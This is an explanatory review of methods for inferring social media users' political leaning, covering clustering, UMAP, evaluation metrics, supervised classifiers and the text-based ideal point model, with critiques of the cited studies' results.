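# Inferring Social Media Users' Political Leaning Without Labels

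## What it means to infer leaning without labels

Inferring political leaning from social media means using a person's posts to work out which party or political side they favour. Some methods also use records of whom they follow or repost. The output may be a party's name, a broad side such as left or right, or a position on a scale. Political scientists have long estimated legislators' politics from their votes, but ordinary people leave no such record. Surveys reach ordinary people, but they are expensive and miss those who decline to answer, as Ameen and Healey (2026) point out in *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses*. Millions of users post on social media, and researchers use leanings estimated from those posts to study polarisation, trace disinformation and try to forecast elections.

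The usual approach is supervised. A researcher finds users whose politics are known, labels them, and trains a classifier on the examples. Darwish, Stefanov and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised User Stance Detection on Twitter*, estimate that labelling 50 to 100 users takes one to two hours or more, and the person doing it has to understand the dispute. An unsupervised method groups users who resemble one another, without labelled examples of the users it will classify. But two users may be alike because they back the same party, or because they both write about football. For the groups to correspond to parties, political information has to enter the process somewhere, and much of the work of judging these methods is finding out where.

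### Ideology, leaning, party and stance

Papers in this field often use "ideology" and "political leaning" interchangeably, but Fagni and Cresci (2022), in *Fine-Grained Prediction of Political Leaning on Social Media with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, distinguish them. Ideology is the set of ideas underlying a person's political preferences, and it is not directly observed. Political leaning is the practical preference, such as a favoured party. Leaning can be coarse (a side, or "pole") or fine (one party among several), and political scientists call the fine version party identification. A party can move along the left-right scale between elections while keeping its supporters, so a user's party and their position on the scale are separate facts.

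A stance is narrower than a political leaning because it is a position towards a single target, which may be a politician, a policy, an event or a claim. Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection*, give the example of a post declaring life sacred on all levels, which counts as "against" when the target is the legalisation of abortion. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, distinguish stance from ideology by stability and scope. A group shares an ideology and applies it across topics, whereas a stance varies from person to person and always has a target. A method that separates supporters from opponents of one politician has therefore detected a stance. This may be nearly as good as knowing a user's party in a two-party country, but in a country with eight parties it does little to identify which one the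 user supports.

The political leaning assigned to a person depends on how it is measured. Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2025), in *A political spectrograph*, compared ways of measuring ideology in the United States. Scores based on agreement with policy positions broadly matched people's descriptions of themselves as liberal or conservative, but were systematically more centrist and more liberal. The same inference method may therefore score differently depending on which kind of label it is tested against.

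### From posts to user vectors

Most of the unsupervised systems follow the same steps: they turn posts into numbers, combine the numbers into one list per user, reduce the lists to a few dimensions, cluster the users, and name the clusters. For example, Fagni and Cresci's study of eight Italian parties scores each tweet by its similarity to each party's output, builds a user's list from the highest scores, and names clusters after the party accounts in them.

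The list of numbers that represents a post or a user is called an embedding, or vector. Text embeddings commonly come from a neural network that has already learned, from large amounts of writing, to give similar passages similar numbers. Its measure of similarity comes from that earlier training, and de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, warn that any biases in such a model pass into the data. A more basic difficulty is that similarity may depend more on subject matter than on opinion, so that two opposed posts about immigration get similar numbers.

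The simplest way to represent a user is to average the vectors of their posts. This weights every post equally, so ten political posts among two hundred about other things barely change the average. Averaging only the most political posts avoids this dilution but requires a way to identify them.

A user vector can also come from behaviour. Darwish and colleagues give the example of someone who has reposted three accounts 5, 100 and 895 times. Dividing each count by the total of 1,000 gives the vector (0.005, 0.100, 0.895), with zeros for every other account in the data.

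The standard way to compare two such vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. A second user with the vector (0, 0.2, 0.8) has a similarity to the first of 0.736 / (0.901 × 0.825), or about 0.99. A third user, who mostly reposts the first account and has the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0), has a similarity to the first user of about 0.02. The formula divides by both lengths, so two users who post in the same proportions have a similarity of exactly 1, even if one posts ten times as much.

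### UMAP and what its maps keep

A vector may have hundreds or thousands of entries, and clustering works badly at that size. As the number of dimensions grows, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its furthest one, so distances become less useful for deciding which points belong together. Systems therefore reduce the number of dimensions before clustering. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method, keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Many recent systems instead use UMAP (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018), which is designed to keep neighbouring points close together.

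UMAP works in two stages. In the first it builds a graph: for each point i it finds the k nearest neighbours (15 by default) and gives the link to neighbour j the weight

w(i, j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρ) / σ)

where d is distance, ρ is the distance from i to its closest neighbour, and σ is a scale that makes the k weights add up to log₂ k. Both ρ and σ are specific to the point, so every user has a private ruler. Someone in a crowded region and someone in a nearly empty one end up with the same total weight, about 3.9 when k is 15. The link from i to j may differ in weight from the link back, and UMAP merges two weights a and b into a + b − ab. In the second stage it lays the graph out in a few dimensions. Linked points attract each other, randomly sampled points repel, and the forces weaken step by step until the layout settles.

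The resulting map is good at keeping near neighbours close together, but much less reliable in other respects. Its axes have no meaning. Differences in density partly disappear, as expected when each point has its own distance scale. Sources disagree about the distances between clusters. The *Frequently Asked Questions* in the documentation for umap-learn, the main UMAP software, lists meaningful distances between clusters among the algorithm's goals. De Bodt and colleagues, including McInnes himself, write that in this family of methods such distances do not indicate the distances in the original data. Their later, more cautious statement seems the safer guide. It also agrees with a test in *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) on data made of three spheres. UMAP kept the spheres apart, but their relative positions differed from the original and changed from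 map to map. A reader therefore cannot infer anything about the parties' politics from a map that shows party A closer to party B than to party C.

Gaps between clusters also mislead. In the spheres test, the map placed the clusters further apart than they were in the original data. De Bodt and colleagues describe a similar effect in genetic data, where a child of parents from two continents may appear inside one continent's cluster instead of between the two. A user torn between two parties could likewise appear among one party's supporters, and the map would make the electorate look more divided than it is. McInnes and colleagues add that UMAP can find structure in pure noise, and that the risk is greatest with small, noisy samples. Raising k helps somewhat but loses fine detail.

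For these reasons, de Bodt and colleagues advise against clustering on two-dimensional maps. They write that reducing to five or ten dimensions has given promising clusters, but that the approach still needs benchmarks and theory. Studies differ in how many dimensions they keep. *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (2026) describes clustering posts in five dimensions and plotting them in two, while *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) reports a reduction from 4,096 dimensions to 128.

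### Four clustering algorithms

K-means needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It places k centres, assigns each user to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its users, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It works best when clusters are roughly round. It also assigns every user to a cluster, even those who hardly mention politics.

A Gaussian mixture model also requires choosing k, the number of clusters. It describes the data as k overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, spread and tilt, so it can fit a long, thin cluster that k-means would split in two. The model gives each user a probability of belonging to each cloud, and researchers usually assign the user to the most probable one.

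Mean Shift clusters points by finding peaks of density. Each point moves repeatedly to the weighted average of the points around it, which takes it toward denser areas, and points that reach the same peak form a cluster. The researcher does not choose the number of clusters but does set or estimate a bandwidth, the width of the neighbourhood that counts in the average. A wider bandwidth yields fewer clusters. Darwish and colleagues treat users at peaks reached by only a few points as outliers and exclude them.

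HDBSCAN also relies on density. Its predecessor, DBSCAN, applies one density threshold everywhere, so it works poorly when some groups are denser than others. HDBSCAN examines a hierarchy of thresholds and keeps the groups that persist across many of them. Researchers must set a minimum cluster size but not the number of clusters, and the algorithm marks points in sparse regions as noise.

Scores are hard to compare when an algorithm can leave points out of every cluster as noise. umap-learn's *Using UMAP for Clustering* demonstrates this on images of handwritten digits. After PCA had reduced the images to 50 dimensions, HDBSCAN put only 17 per cent of them in clusters, and on those its agreement with the true digits was 0.99 out of 1. After a UMAP reduction, it clustered more than 99 per cent of the images and scored 0.93 on those, a lower score but a far more useful result. Coverage matters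 for political users too, since the users an algorithm leaves out are likely to be the ones whose politics are hardest to read.

### Scoring clusters against labels

Researchers test the groups by comparing them with labels they take as correct. In an example with invented numbers, 100 users support three parties. A method sorts the users into three clusters and names each cluster after the party whose official account falls inside it.

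| True party | Cluster named A | Cluster named B | Cluster named C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 5 | 7 | 60 |
| B | 6 | 22 | 2 | 30 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 56 | 30 | 14 | 100 |

Precision is the share of users in a named cluster who support that party. For A it is 48/56, or 0.86. Recall is the share of a party's supporters who are in that party's cluster. For A it is 48/60, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. It is 0.83 for A, 0.73 for B and 0.42 for C.

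Macro F1, which weights the three parties equally, is 0.66. Weighted F1, which weights each party by its number of supporters, is 0.76. Macro F1 is lower because the method does poorly on the smallest party, which makes up only a tenth of the users. A rule that labels everyone a supporter of A would get 60 per cent of users right, with a weighted F1 of 0.45 and a macro F1 of 0.25. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many parties there were and how much they differed in size.

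Purity is the share of users who carry the most common label in their cluster, whatever the cluster is named. These users number 48 of 56 in the first cluster, 22 of 30 in the second, and 7 of 14 in the third, which is named C although it has more supporters of A than of C. Overall purity is therefore 77/100. The share of users with the correct name is lower, 75/100, because the third cluster got its name from the party account, and that name fits only five of its members. Purity equals the accuracy of looking at the labels and naming each cluster after its most common one, and no other way of naming the clusters can be more accurate. It also rises as clusters get smaller, reaching 1 when every user is alone in a cluster.

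Micro F1 is normally computed by pooling the counts over all parties. When each user has one true party and one predicted party, micro precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy. Fagni and Cresci report "micro" precision and recall that differ from each other, so their figures behave like weighted averages. An average F1 can also be lower than both the average precision and the average recall, which can look like a misprint. If one party has precision 1 and recall 0.1, and another has precision 0.1 and recall 1, average precision and average recall are both 0.55, but each party's F1 is 0.18, and so is the average.

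### Where political knowledge enters

"Unsupervised" describes how a researcher fits a method to users. Political knowledge can still enter in other ways, and there are five places to check for it.

1. **The choice of users and keywords.** Darwish and colleagues start from tweets containing words about a chosen topic and keep the most active users, who often hold strong views. Ameen and Healey collect posts by searching for political keywords. Somebody had to know which words mark the dispute, and the sample that results is probably easier to divide than the public at large.

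2. **Seed accounts.** Accounts of known politics, such as the parties' own, can serve merely as pivots that name a finished cluster. They can also do much more. Fagni and Cresci train a classifier to recognise which party's account posted a tweet, a form of distant supervision, and build their user vectors from its scores. No ordinary user has a label at the start, but the parties define the space in which the users will lie.

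3. **The number of clusters.** Asking k-means for as many clusters as there are parties supplies the number of sides in advance. Fagni and Cresci ask for eight clusters when predicting parties and three when predicting poles. Ameen and Healey instead settle on 36 from the shape of a curve that measures how tightly the clusters fit, which takes no political knowledge.

4. **Tuning on labelled users.** Each system involves many settings: the algorithm, the number of dimensions, which optional steps to run. Fagni and Cresci try several configurations on a validation set of labelled users and apply the best to the test users. This is a lighter use of labels than training, but nobody could repeat the step in a country where no labelled users exist.

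5. **The naming of clusters.** Darwish and colleagues have people inspect the accounts and hashtags typical of each cluster, a job of minutes. Fagni and Cresci let the party accounts decide. Ameen and Healey, who place posts rather than users, average the ratings of the news outlets that a cluster's posts cite, taking the ratings from AllSides, a website that scores outlets from left to right. Their names therefore depend on AllSides' judgement of the press, and on the minority of posts that cite a rated outlet at all.

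## Supervised classifiers tested on politically quiet users

By 2011 researchers had reported that classifiers could tell Republican from Democratic Twitter users with up to 95 per cent accuracy. They had trained and tested them on politicians, people who had registered under a party in a Twitter directory, and people who named their politics in their profiles. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, asked whether the classifiers would be as accurate on people who seldom discuss politics. They included their own earlier work among the studies that had reported high accuracy without cautioning that it might not extend to such people.

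### Politicians, partisans and modest users

Cohen and Ruths gathered three groups of American users in May 2012, with up to 1,000 recent tweets from each user. The "figures" were state governors, senators and members of the House of Representatives. The "active" users declared a party or ideology in their profiles. Each of these profiles was checked by hand, because a person may mention a party only to attack it.

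For the third group, the "modest" users, Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 users whose profiles mentioned no party and no partisan hashtag. People had to read these users' tweets to label them, and 1,000 tweets per user was too many to read, so Cohen and Ruths kept at most ten political tweets per user, which they found by hashtag. They used only hashtags that were common among politicians and that both parties used about equally. Hashtags that one party's politicians strongly preferred would have filled the group with people whose tweets contained a partisan keyword, and such people are easy to classify. Five paid workers then read the tweets of each of 1,500 users and chose Republican, Democrat or unknown. A user stayed in the group if at least three workers agreed on a party.

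Only about a fifth of the 1,500 passed. The paper gives the final number as 327 in one place and 262 in another. For the rest, five readers shown a selection of political tweets did not reach a majority for either party. The modest users who remained, roughly 3 per cent of the original 10,000, were therefore still more openly political than most people on Twitter.

The classifier was a support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the boundary best separating two labelled groups. It used the words, hashtags and mentions that best distinguished the parties, along with each user's posting habits and number of connections. Cohen and Ruths trained it on nine tenths of a group and tested it on the remaining tenth, then repeated this with a different tenth each time until every user had been tested. The last column below is calculated from the group sizes.

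| Group | Republicans | Democrats | Accuracy | Always guessing the larger party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 203 | 194 | 91% | 51% |
| Active | 860 | 977 | 84% | 53% |
| Modest | 105 | 157 | 68% | 60% |

The classifier beat the blind guess by 40 percentage points on politicians and by 8 on modest users. Much of the drop occurs because modest users' language differs less between the two sides. When Cohen and Ruths modelled the topics typical of Republicans and Democrats, the two sets overlapped by 37 per cent among politicians and 61 per cent among modest users. The hashtag #obamacare ranked fifth among politicians and 4,113th among modest users.

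They also trained a classifier on each group and applied it to the others, but the paper reports the results inconsistently. According to the text, the transferred classifiers did worse than chance, and the one trained on politicians classified only 11 per cent of modest users correctly. In the table, all six transfers score between 54 and 72 per cent. The table is easier to believe, because with two parties, a classifier that is right 11 per cent of the time would be right 89 per cent of the time if someone swapped its answers.

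The table does not say which axis is the training group, so the politician-trained classifier scored either 66 or 54 per cent on modest users. Always guessing Democrat would score 60 per cent, so neither result is much use. If the rows are the training groups, as is usual, the classifier trained on active users scored 69 per cent on modest users, about the same as one trained on modest users. That would suggest that modest users are hard to classify whichever group the classifier is trained on.

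### Asking users for their own ideology

Cohen and Ruths' labels for modest users came from strangers' impressions of a few tweets. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) argued in *Beyond Binary Labels* that such labels may be wrong, so they asked the users themselves. They recruited 3,938 Americans through the survey platform Qualtrics and paid each three dollars. Participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale from "very conservative" to "very liberal", or chose "apathetic" or "other". The researchers dropped the 399 people who chose either of the last two and downloaded up to 3,200 tweets from each participant.

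A self-reported label does not depend on what a person posts, so the sample can include people who never tweet about politics. But people who answer paid surveys are not a random sample of Twitter users, and about two thirds of these respondents were women. The label also records ideology rather than party identification, and people may understand the ideological terms differently. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues cite earlier work finding that many Americans take "conservative" to mean religious.

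For comparison, the researchers built a second set of 13,651 users in the way earlier studies had. Each user followed all four listed politicians on one side and none of the four on the other. One list included Bernie Sanders and Joe Biden, and the other included Ted Cruz and Marco Rubio.

They described each user's text in five ways:

- the frequencies of 6,060 common words
- the categories of a psychological dictionary, such as family or religion
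- 500 clusters of words with related meanings
- scores for emotions
- the frequencies of 234 political terms, including the names of politicians and news media

They measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen liberal as more liberal than a randomly chosen conservative. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The table gives results for two of the five descriptions. "Own" means the classifier trained on other users from the same row, and "followers" means it trained on the politicians' followers.

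| Users to tell apart | Word clusters, own | Word clusters, followers | Political terms, own | Political terms, followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative / very liberal | 0.785 | 0.708 | 0.785 | 0.766 |
| Conservative / liberal | 0.662 | 0.627 | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Moderately conservative / moderately liberal | 0.581 | 0.571 | 0.590 | 0.625 |
| Followers of conservative / liberal politicians | 0.891 | – | 0.972 | – |

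(The caption to the original results swaps training and test groups. That reading would have the follower-trained classifier scoring 0.928 on the two extremes, far above the 0.785 from training on the extremes themselves, so the table here follows the paper's text.)

Using political terms, the classifier was nearly perfect on the politicians' followers but only slightly better than chance on moderates. Political terms made up nearly 3 per cent of the followers' words, compared with 0.76 per cent for very conservative and very liberal users and 0.36 per cent for those in the middle of the scale. People who follow four politicians from one side therefore poorly represent even people who call themselves very liberal, let alone everyone else.

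The "followers" columns show that, with word clusters, training on followers lowered scores by up to 0.08. With political terms, scores barely fell, and training on followers gave better results on moderates than training on moderates did, perhaps because the set of followers was more than ten times larger. Training on outspoken users therefore did limited harm in this study, and the inflated scores came from testing on them.

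Placing users on the seven-point scale was harder still. The best model chose the right position 27.6 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent for always choosing the most common one. Most of an ordinary classifier's mistakes were off by only one position. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues also conclude that calling oneself "very" liberal or conservative indicates political engagement more than ideological position.

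The words that separated the groups were often not political. Very conservative users wrote more about God, prayer and family. Among moderates, one of the best markers of a liberal was a cluster of words that included the names of British television performers. Such words can improve a classifier's accuracy within the sample, but they indicate religion or taste, which correlate with politics only in some populations.

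### Speeches, websites and wikis

Yan, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Congressional Classification Challenge*, measured how far partisan vocabulary carries over from one kind of text to another. They collected speeches from the US Congress, articles from the liberal site Salon and the conservative site Townhall, and pages from two political encyclopedias, RationalWiki and Conservapedia. All of this is overtly political writing, so quiet authors are not the difficulty here. A standard classifier that used pairs of adjacent words gave these AUCs:

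| Trained on | Tested on Congress | Tested on Salon and Townhall | Tested on the wikis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Salon and Townhall | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| The wikis | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The classifier did well when trained and tested on the same source, but was often no better than chance when tested on a different one, even though the training and test texts came from the same year. A technique for finding features common to two sources raised the best cross-source result, from training on Congress and testing on the websites, to only 0.69.

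There are two possible explanations. The classifier may have learned quirks of its training texts and missed a partisan vocabulary that all the sources share, or the sources may share no such vocabulary. To test this, Yan and colleagues trained a classifier on congressional speeches plus a growing share of the Salon and Townhall articles. If the sources shared a partisan vocabulary, the speeches should have helped, or at least done no harm. They never helped, and they made the results worse once the training data included a tenth of the articles. This is fairly good evidence that the sources share no partisan vocabulary, so the words that identify a Salon article need not identify a speech by a Democrat in Congress.

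Classifiers trained on speeches about taxes, health care or climate change did much better on articles about the same subject, but those trained on speeches about abortion did badly. Yan and colleagues also tested classifiers on members of the House, pooling all the text from each member. A classifier trained on floor speeches identified the party behind press releases with an AUC of 0.99, and one trained on press releases scored 0.93 on floor speeches. In this test, the same people produced both kinds of text, and each prediction drew on far more text than a single article. Even so, the text gave almost no indication of who was more liberal or conservative *within* a party.

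### Tests of transfer in 2025 and 2026

Newer language models have reduced the problem but not removed it. For *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, Volf and Simko (2025) assembled twelve American datasets of news articles, party statements, podcast descriptions and tweets, and fine-tuned several existing language models, training them further on labelled examples. The best base-size model was one its makers had already trained on political news. When it was trained to classify texts as left, centre or right using a single dataset, its average F1 was 81 out of 100 on new texts from that dataset and 46 on the other datasets. When it was trained on nine datasets at once, it averaged 85 on new texts from those and 64 on a tenth that it had not trained on. A larger model scored 75 and 66, so its gap was narrower mainly because it did worse on familiar text. The averages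 mix two-way and three-way tasks, so they give only a rough idea of how much training on more datasets helped. The scores on the tenth dataset are also probably a little high, because Volf and Simko used labelled texts from it to decide which stage of training to keep.

Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, had more success. They trained models on speeches in the German parliament, using the applause and heckling in the official record to determine which parties agreed with each speaker. They added the parties' answers to an official voting guide, and had a language model rewrite all the texts in several styles, including that of social media posts. They then tested the models on 535,200 tweets, split evenly among six parties, so random guessing would be right 17 per cent of the time. The models named the right party for 50 to 65 per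 cent of shorter tweets and more than 80 per cent of tweets of at least 50 words.

These tweets came from members of the same parliament that had supplied the speeches, so the result resembles Yan and colleagues' success with press releases. It is evidence that a classifier trained on politicians' speeches can classify politicians' tweets. It doesn't show that the classifier would work on voters, and the effect of length is a reason for doubt, since a quiet user may post only a few short remarks on politics.

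Transfer between platforms may be easier. Ameen and Healey draw a line between the centres of two politically opposed clusters of posts and score every post by its position along that line. They report that the scores are comparable across Bluesky, Truth Social and X. But they found the posts by keyword search, so their test, like the other two, leaves out people who rarely discuss politics.

### What clustering does and does not escape

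A method without training labels has no training vocabulary to carry into the wrong setting, which is a reason to favor unsupervised methods, though not proof that they are better. Clustering starts afresh with each set of users, which is sensible if partisanship takes a different form in each source, as Yan and colleagues' experiment suggests.

But Cohen and Ruths' 68 per cent came from a classifier both trained and tested on modest users, with no transfer from another group. Even with labels to show which differences between people mattered, it beat the blind guess by only eight points. A clustering algorithm working from the same text would have less guidance, and might well divide the users by religion, age or taste in television. Ncib (2025), in *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology*, lists this mismatch between topics and ideological categories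 among the known weaknesses of unsupervised text analysis. None of these studies ran a clustering method on quiet users, so how badly it would do is unknown.

Cohen and Ruths suggested looking beyond text, to whom people follow and what those accounts do. Behaviour may well be a stronger signal than text, but only for people who produce enough of it. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), a study of the system in which X users rate explanatory notes on posts, infers raters' leanings from their ratings and includes only raters with at least 30. Darwish and colleagues also cluster only the most active users. These rules make the estimates more reliable but provide none for less active users.

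Distant supervision also has the same training vocabulary problem, since Fagni and Cresci's party-trained classifier learns from political professionals but has to classify the public. The survey results are somewhat encouraging because political terms carried over well from partisan followers to other people, but moderates used so few of these terms that the classifier had little evidence to go on.

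The easiest test users to find are those who announce their politics, and testing on them inflates scores for every kind of method, including clustering. If a clustering method gets 90 per cent of such users right, that score should be compared with the 84 per cent that Cohen and Ruths' classifier achieved on users who declared their politics, not the 68 per cent it achieved on politically modest users.

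## A topic model that places politicians by their tweets

Legislators are convenient for testing a method that learns without labels because they write a great deal, nearly all of it about politics, and their votes provide a separate record to check the results against. Vafa, Naidu and Blei (2020), in *Text-Based Ideal Points*, tested a model that places US senators on a line using only the words of their speeches or tweets. Although the model assigns positions rather than clusters, it faces the same difficulty as the clustering systems, which is that people's words differ for many reasons, only some of them political.

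### Positions from votes

An ideal point is a person's estimated position on a political scale. Political scientists usually estimate it from roll-call votes, which record how each legislator voted on each bill. In the version that Vafa and colleagues use as their benchmark, the probability that a senator votes for a bill is

P(yea) = σ(α + xη), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the senator's ideal point, α is the bill's popularity and η is its polarity, or how sharply it divides the two ends of the scale. On a divisive bill with α = 0 and η = 2, a senator at +1 votes yea with probability 0.88 and a senator at −1 with probability 0.12. On a routine bill with α = 4 and η = 0, both vote yea with probability 0.98. Researchers find the values of x, α and η that best fit the recorded votes, without using anyone's party, and senators who usually vote together end up close to each other.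 NOMINATE, the best-known family of vote-based scores, also assumes that a legislator tends to vote for the outcome nearer to their position.

Votes don't record the reasons behind them, so when a politician's votes and text suggest different positions, the votes may be misleading. Bernie Sanders voted against a bill to cut back surveillance under the Patriot Act because he thought it did not cut enough. One Democrat and 30 Republicans voted with him, but nearly all of the Republicans wanted no cuts. Votes like this help explain why the benchmark ranks him only the 17th most liberal senator. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (Meisels, Huang and Tang, 2026) describes the same fault in NOMINATE, which places well-known progressives among the moderate Democrats. The fault is known as the "AOC problem", after the progressive congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

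### Wordfish

Slapin and Proksch (2008) introduced Wordfish in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time-Series Party Positions from Texts* and used it to place German parties between 1990 and 2005. Wordfish treats each word somewhat like a bill that legislators vote on. The expected number of times an author uses a word is exp(s + p + bx), where s reflects how much the author writes, p how common the word is, x the author's position, and b how strongly the word's use depends on that position. Each word has one b for all subjects, so the method works best when the texts all deal with the same political questions. Otherwise, x may reflect differences in subject. Slapin and Proksch later found, in *How to Avoid Pitfalls in Statistical Analysis of Political Texts*, that this happened with whole German manifestos from 1969 to 2005, where changes in the political agenda dominated the estimates.

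### Word choice within a topic

The text-based ideal point model, or TBIP, gives each word a separate political weight in each topic. It treats the number of times word v appears in document d as a draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with the average

Σₖ θ(d, k) × β(k, v) × exp(x(a) × η(k, v))

The sum runs over the topics k, and a is the document's author. The four quantities are all unknown at the start:

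- θ(d, k) is how much document d is about topic k.
- β(k, v) is how heavily an author at position 0 uses word v when discussing topic k.
- x(a) is the author's ideal point.
- η(k, v) is how much the use of word v in topic k changes with the author's position. Its sign gives the direction of the change.

Vafa and colleagues explain the formula with gun control. Suppose a speech is entirely about guns, with θ = 2, and β = 0.5 for each of three words. If η is 0.7 for "constitution", −0.7 for "violence" and 0 for "gun" (all invented numbers), the expected counts are:

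| Word | Author at −1 | Author at 0 | Author at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| constitution | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| violence | 2.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| gun | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fitting the model means inferring authors' positions from their word counts. A speech that uses "violence" twice and never uses "constitution" is about 16 times as probable from an author at −1 as from one at +1. The number of times it uses "gun" does not affect this ratio. In the real speeches, terms at the liberal end of this topic included "gun violence" and "background checks", and terms at the conservative end included "constitutional rights" and "due process".

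Vafa and colleagues estimate the topics and the political weights from the data. They first fit an ordinary topic model with 50 topics, which ignores who wrote what. Starting from its results, they adjust all four quantities together until the formula fits the observed counts well.

Texts can be similar because they share a subject rather than an opinion, so the model uses topics to separate the two. If one senator talks about guns constantly and another rarely does, θ accounts for that difference, and their positions depend on the words each uses when discussing guns. The модel separates subject from opinion only partly, because a topic such as immigration is broad, and choosing to discuss one part of it can still move an author along the scale.

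The method still relies on some political knowledge. The researchers chose only politicians as authors, and they removed the names of states and cities so that senators would not look politically alike just because they mentioned the same places. Someone also has to decide which end of the scale is the left, because reversing the sign of every x and every η leaves all the expected counts unchanged. Parschan (2026), in *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable*, ran the TBIP repeatedly on German and American texts and had to flip the scale in 54 per cent of cases, close to the half expected by chance. Knowing the politics of one or two authors is enough to set the direction correctly.

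### How closely the positions match votes

Vafa and colleagues compared the TBIP with Wordfish and Wordshoal, which applies Wordfish to each debate separately and then combines the results. The tweet dataset contained 209,779 tweets by members of the 114th Senate (2015–2017). Each cell of the table gives the correlation with vote-based positions, followed by the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the senators.

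| Texts | TBIP | Wordfish | Wordshoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches, 111th Senate | 0.79 / 0.73 | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.64 |
| Speeches, 112th Senate | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.60 / 0.56 |
| Speeches, 113th Senate | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.45 / 0.44 |
| Tweets, 114th Senate | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.87 / 0.80 | – |

(Wordshoal needs to know which debate each text belongs to, so it cannot handle tweets.)

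The TBIP has a large lead on speeches and a small one on tweets, where plain Wordfish already does well. The lead on tweets is larger when measured against NOMINATE scores, at 0.94 to 0.79 in correlation and 0.88 to 0.74 in rank correlation. Vafa and colleagues fitted all three methods themselves, one Senate at a time, which they note is why their results for the older methods differ from published ones.

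### Order within a party

In a chamber with two well-separated parties, a method can reach a correlation of 0.94 by identifying each senator's party and nothing else, so this figure does not show that the tweets reveal nearly everything that the votes do. Suppose the parties are equal in size, their averages are −1 and +1 on both measures, and members are spread around their party's average with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the two measures agree about party but are unrelated within each party, the overall correlation is 1 / (1 + 0.25²), which is 0.94.

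Rank correlation is more informative here. In an evenly split chamber with no overlap between the parties, a method that separates the parties but orders the members of each at random scores 0.75. If the order within each party has a rank correlation of r with the votes, the overall correlation is 0.75 + 0.25r. The TBIP separated the parties almost completely on tweets, so its 0.84 suggests an r of roughly 0.4, and its 0.88 against NOMINATE suggests roughly 0.5. At those values, it would have a moderate ability to tell a centrist from a radical in the same party.

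This is only an estimate, because Vafa and colleagues discuss individuals and do not report correlations within parties. Sanders is at the liberal extreme in both speeches and tweets, and the moderate Republican Susan Collins is near the middle. The researchers also ran the model on 45,927 tweets by 19 candidates for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, where it could not rely on differences between parties. It placed Elizabeth Warren and Sanders at one end, and Steve Bullock and John Delaney, both usually described as moderates, at the other. This is the best evidence that the model can order people within a party, but the order can be compared only with the candidates' reputations.

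It isn't obvious what a better standard would be. Meisels and colleagues compared NOMINATE, scores from campaign donations, and Wordfish positions from website platforms for candidates to the US House from 2016 to 2024. The three agreed fairly well overall because each separated Democrats from Republicans, but their agreement within parties varied widely. Among Democrats, the donation scores had a correlation of 0.017 with NOMINATE and a slightly negative one with the platform positions. Probably some of these measures are poor at distinguishing politicians within a party, and votes, donors and published promises also reflect different things to some extent. Either is a reason to trust these methods more for telling which side someone is on than for telling how far left or right they are.

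### How Jeff Sessions became a moderate

Jeff Sessions, a Republican senator from Alabama, had a conservative voting record, but the TBIP placed him near the centre based on his speeches. To find out why, Vafa and colleagues looked for the speeches that most moved his estimated position towards the centre. One of the most influential attacked DACA, Barack Obama's programme that gave work permits to undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children. Sessions complained that many recipients were in their thirties and called the programme an "adult job legalization program".

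Given that speech's topics, the fitted model's expected count for the word "DACA" is 1.04 at the most liberal position and 0.04 at the most conservative. Under the Poisson formula, the probability of exactly one use is 0.37 at the liberal end and 0.04 at the conservative end, so a single mention favours a liberal author by almost ten to one. The speech's hostility to DACA does not change this, because the formula uses only word counts.

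*Political Text Scaling Meets Computational Semantics* (Nanni et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with two sentences, one blaming migrants for increased crime and the other pointing out that migrants commit fewer crimes than the resident population. The sentences share most of their important words, so a method that counts words gives them similar positions. The same confusion affects Fagni and Cresci's classifier of Italian parties, which isn't a scaling model.

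The same error may also affect the placement of Deb Fischer, a Republican from Nebraska. She was the 11th most extreme senator by votes but only the 43rd by tweets, because she wrote about equal pay for women. The model expects the most liberal senator to use the hashtag #EqualPay 20 times as often as the most conservative one. Vafa and colleagues take Fischer's placement as a real sign of moderation in how she presented herself. But one of the two tweets they quote reads "FACT: 1963 Equal Pay Act enables women to sue for wage discrimination." That could easily be an argument that existing law is enough and that the Democrats' new bill is unnecessary.

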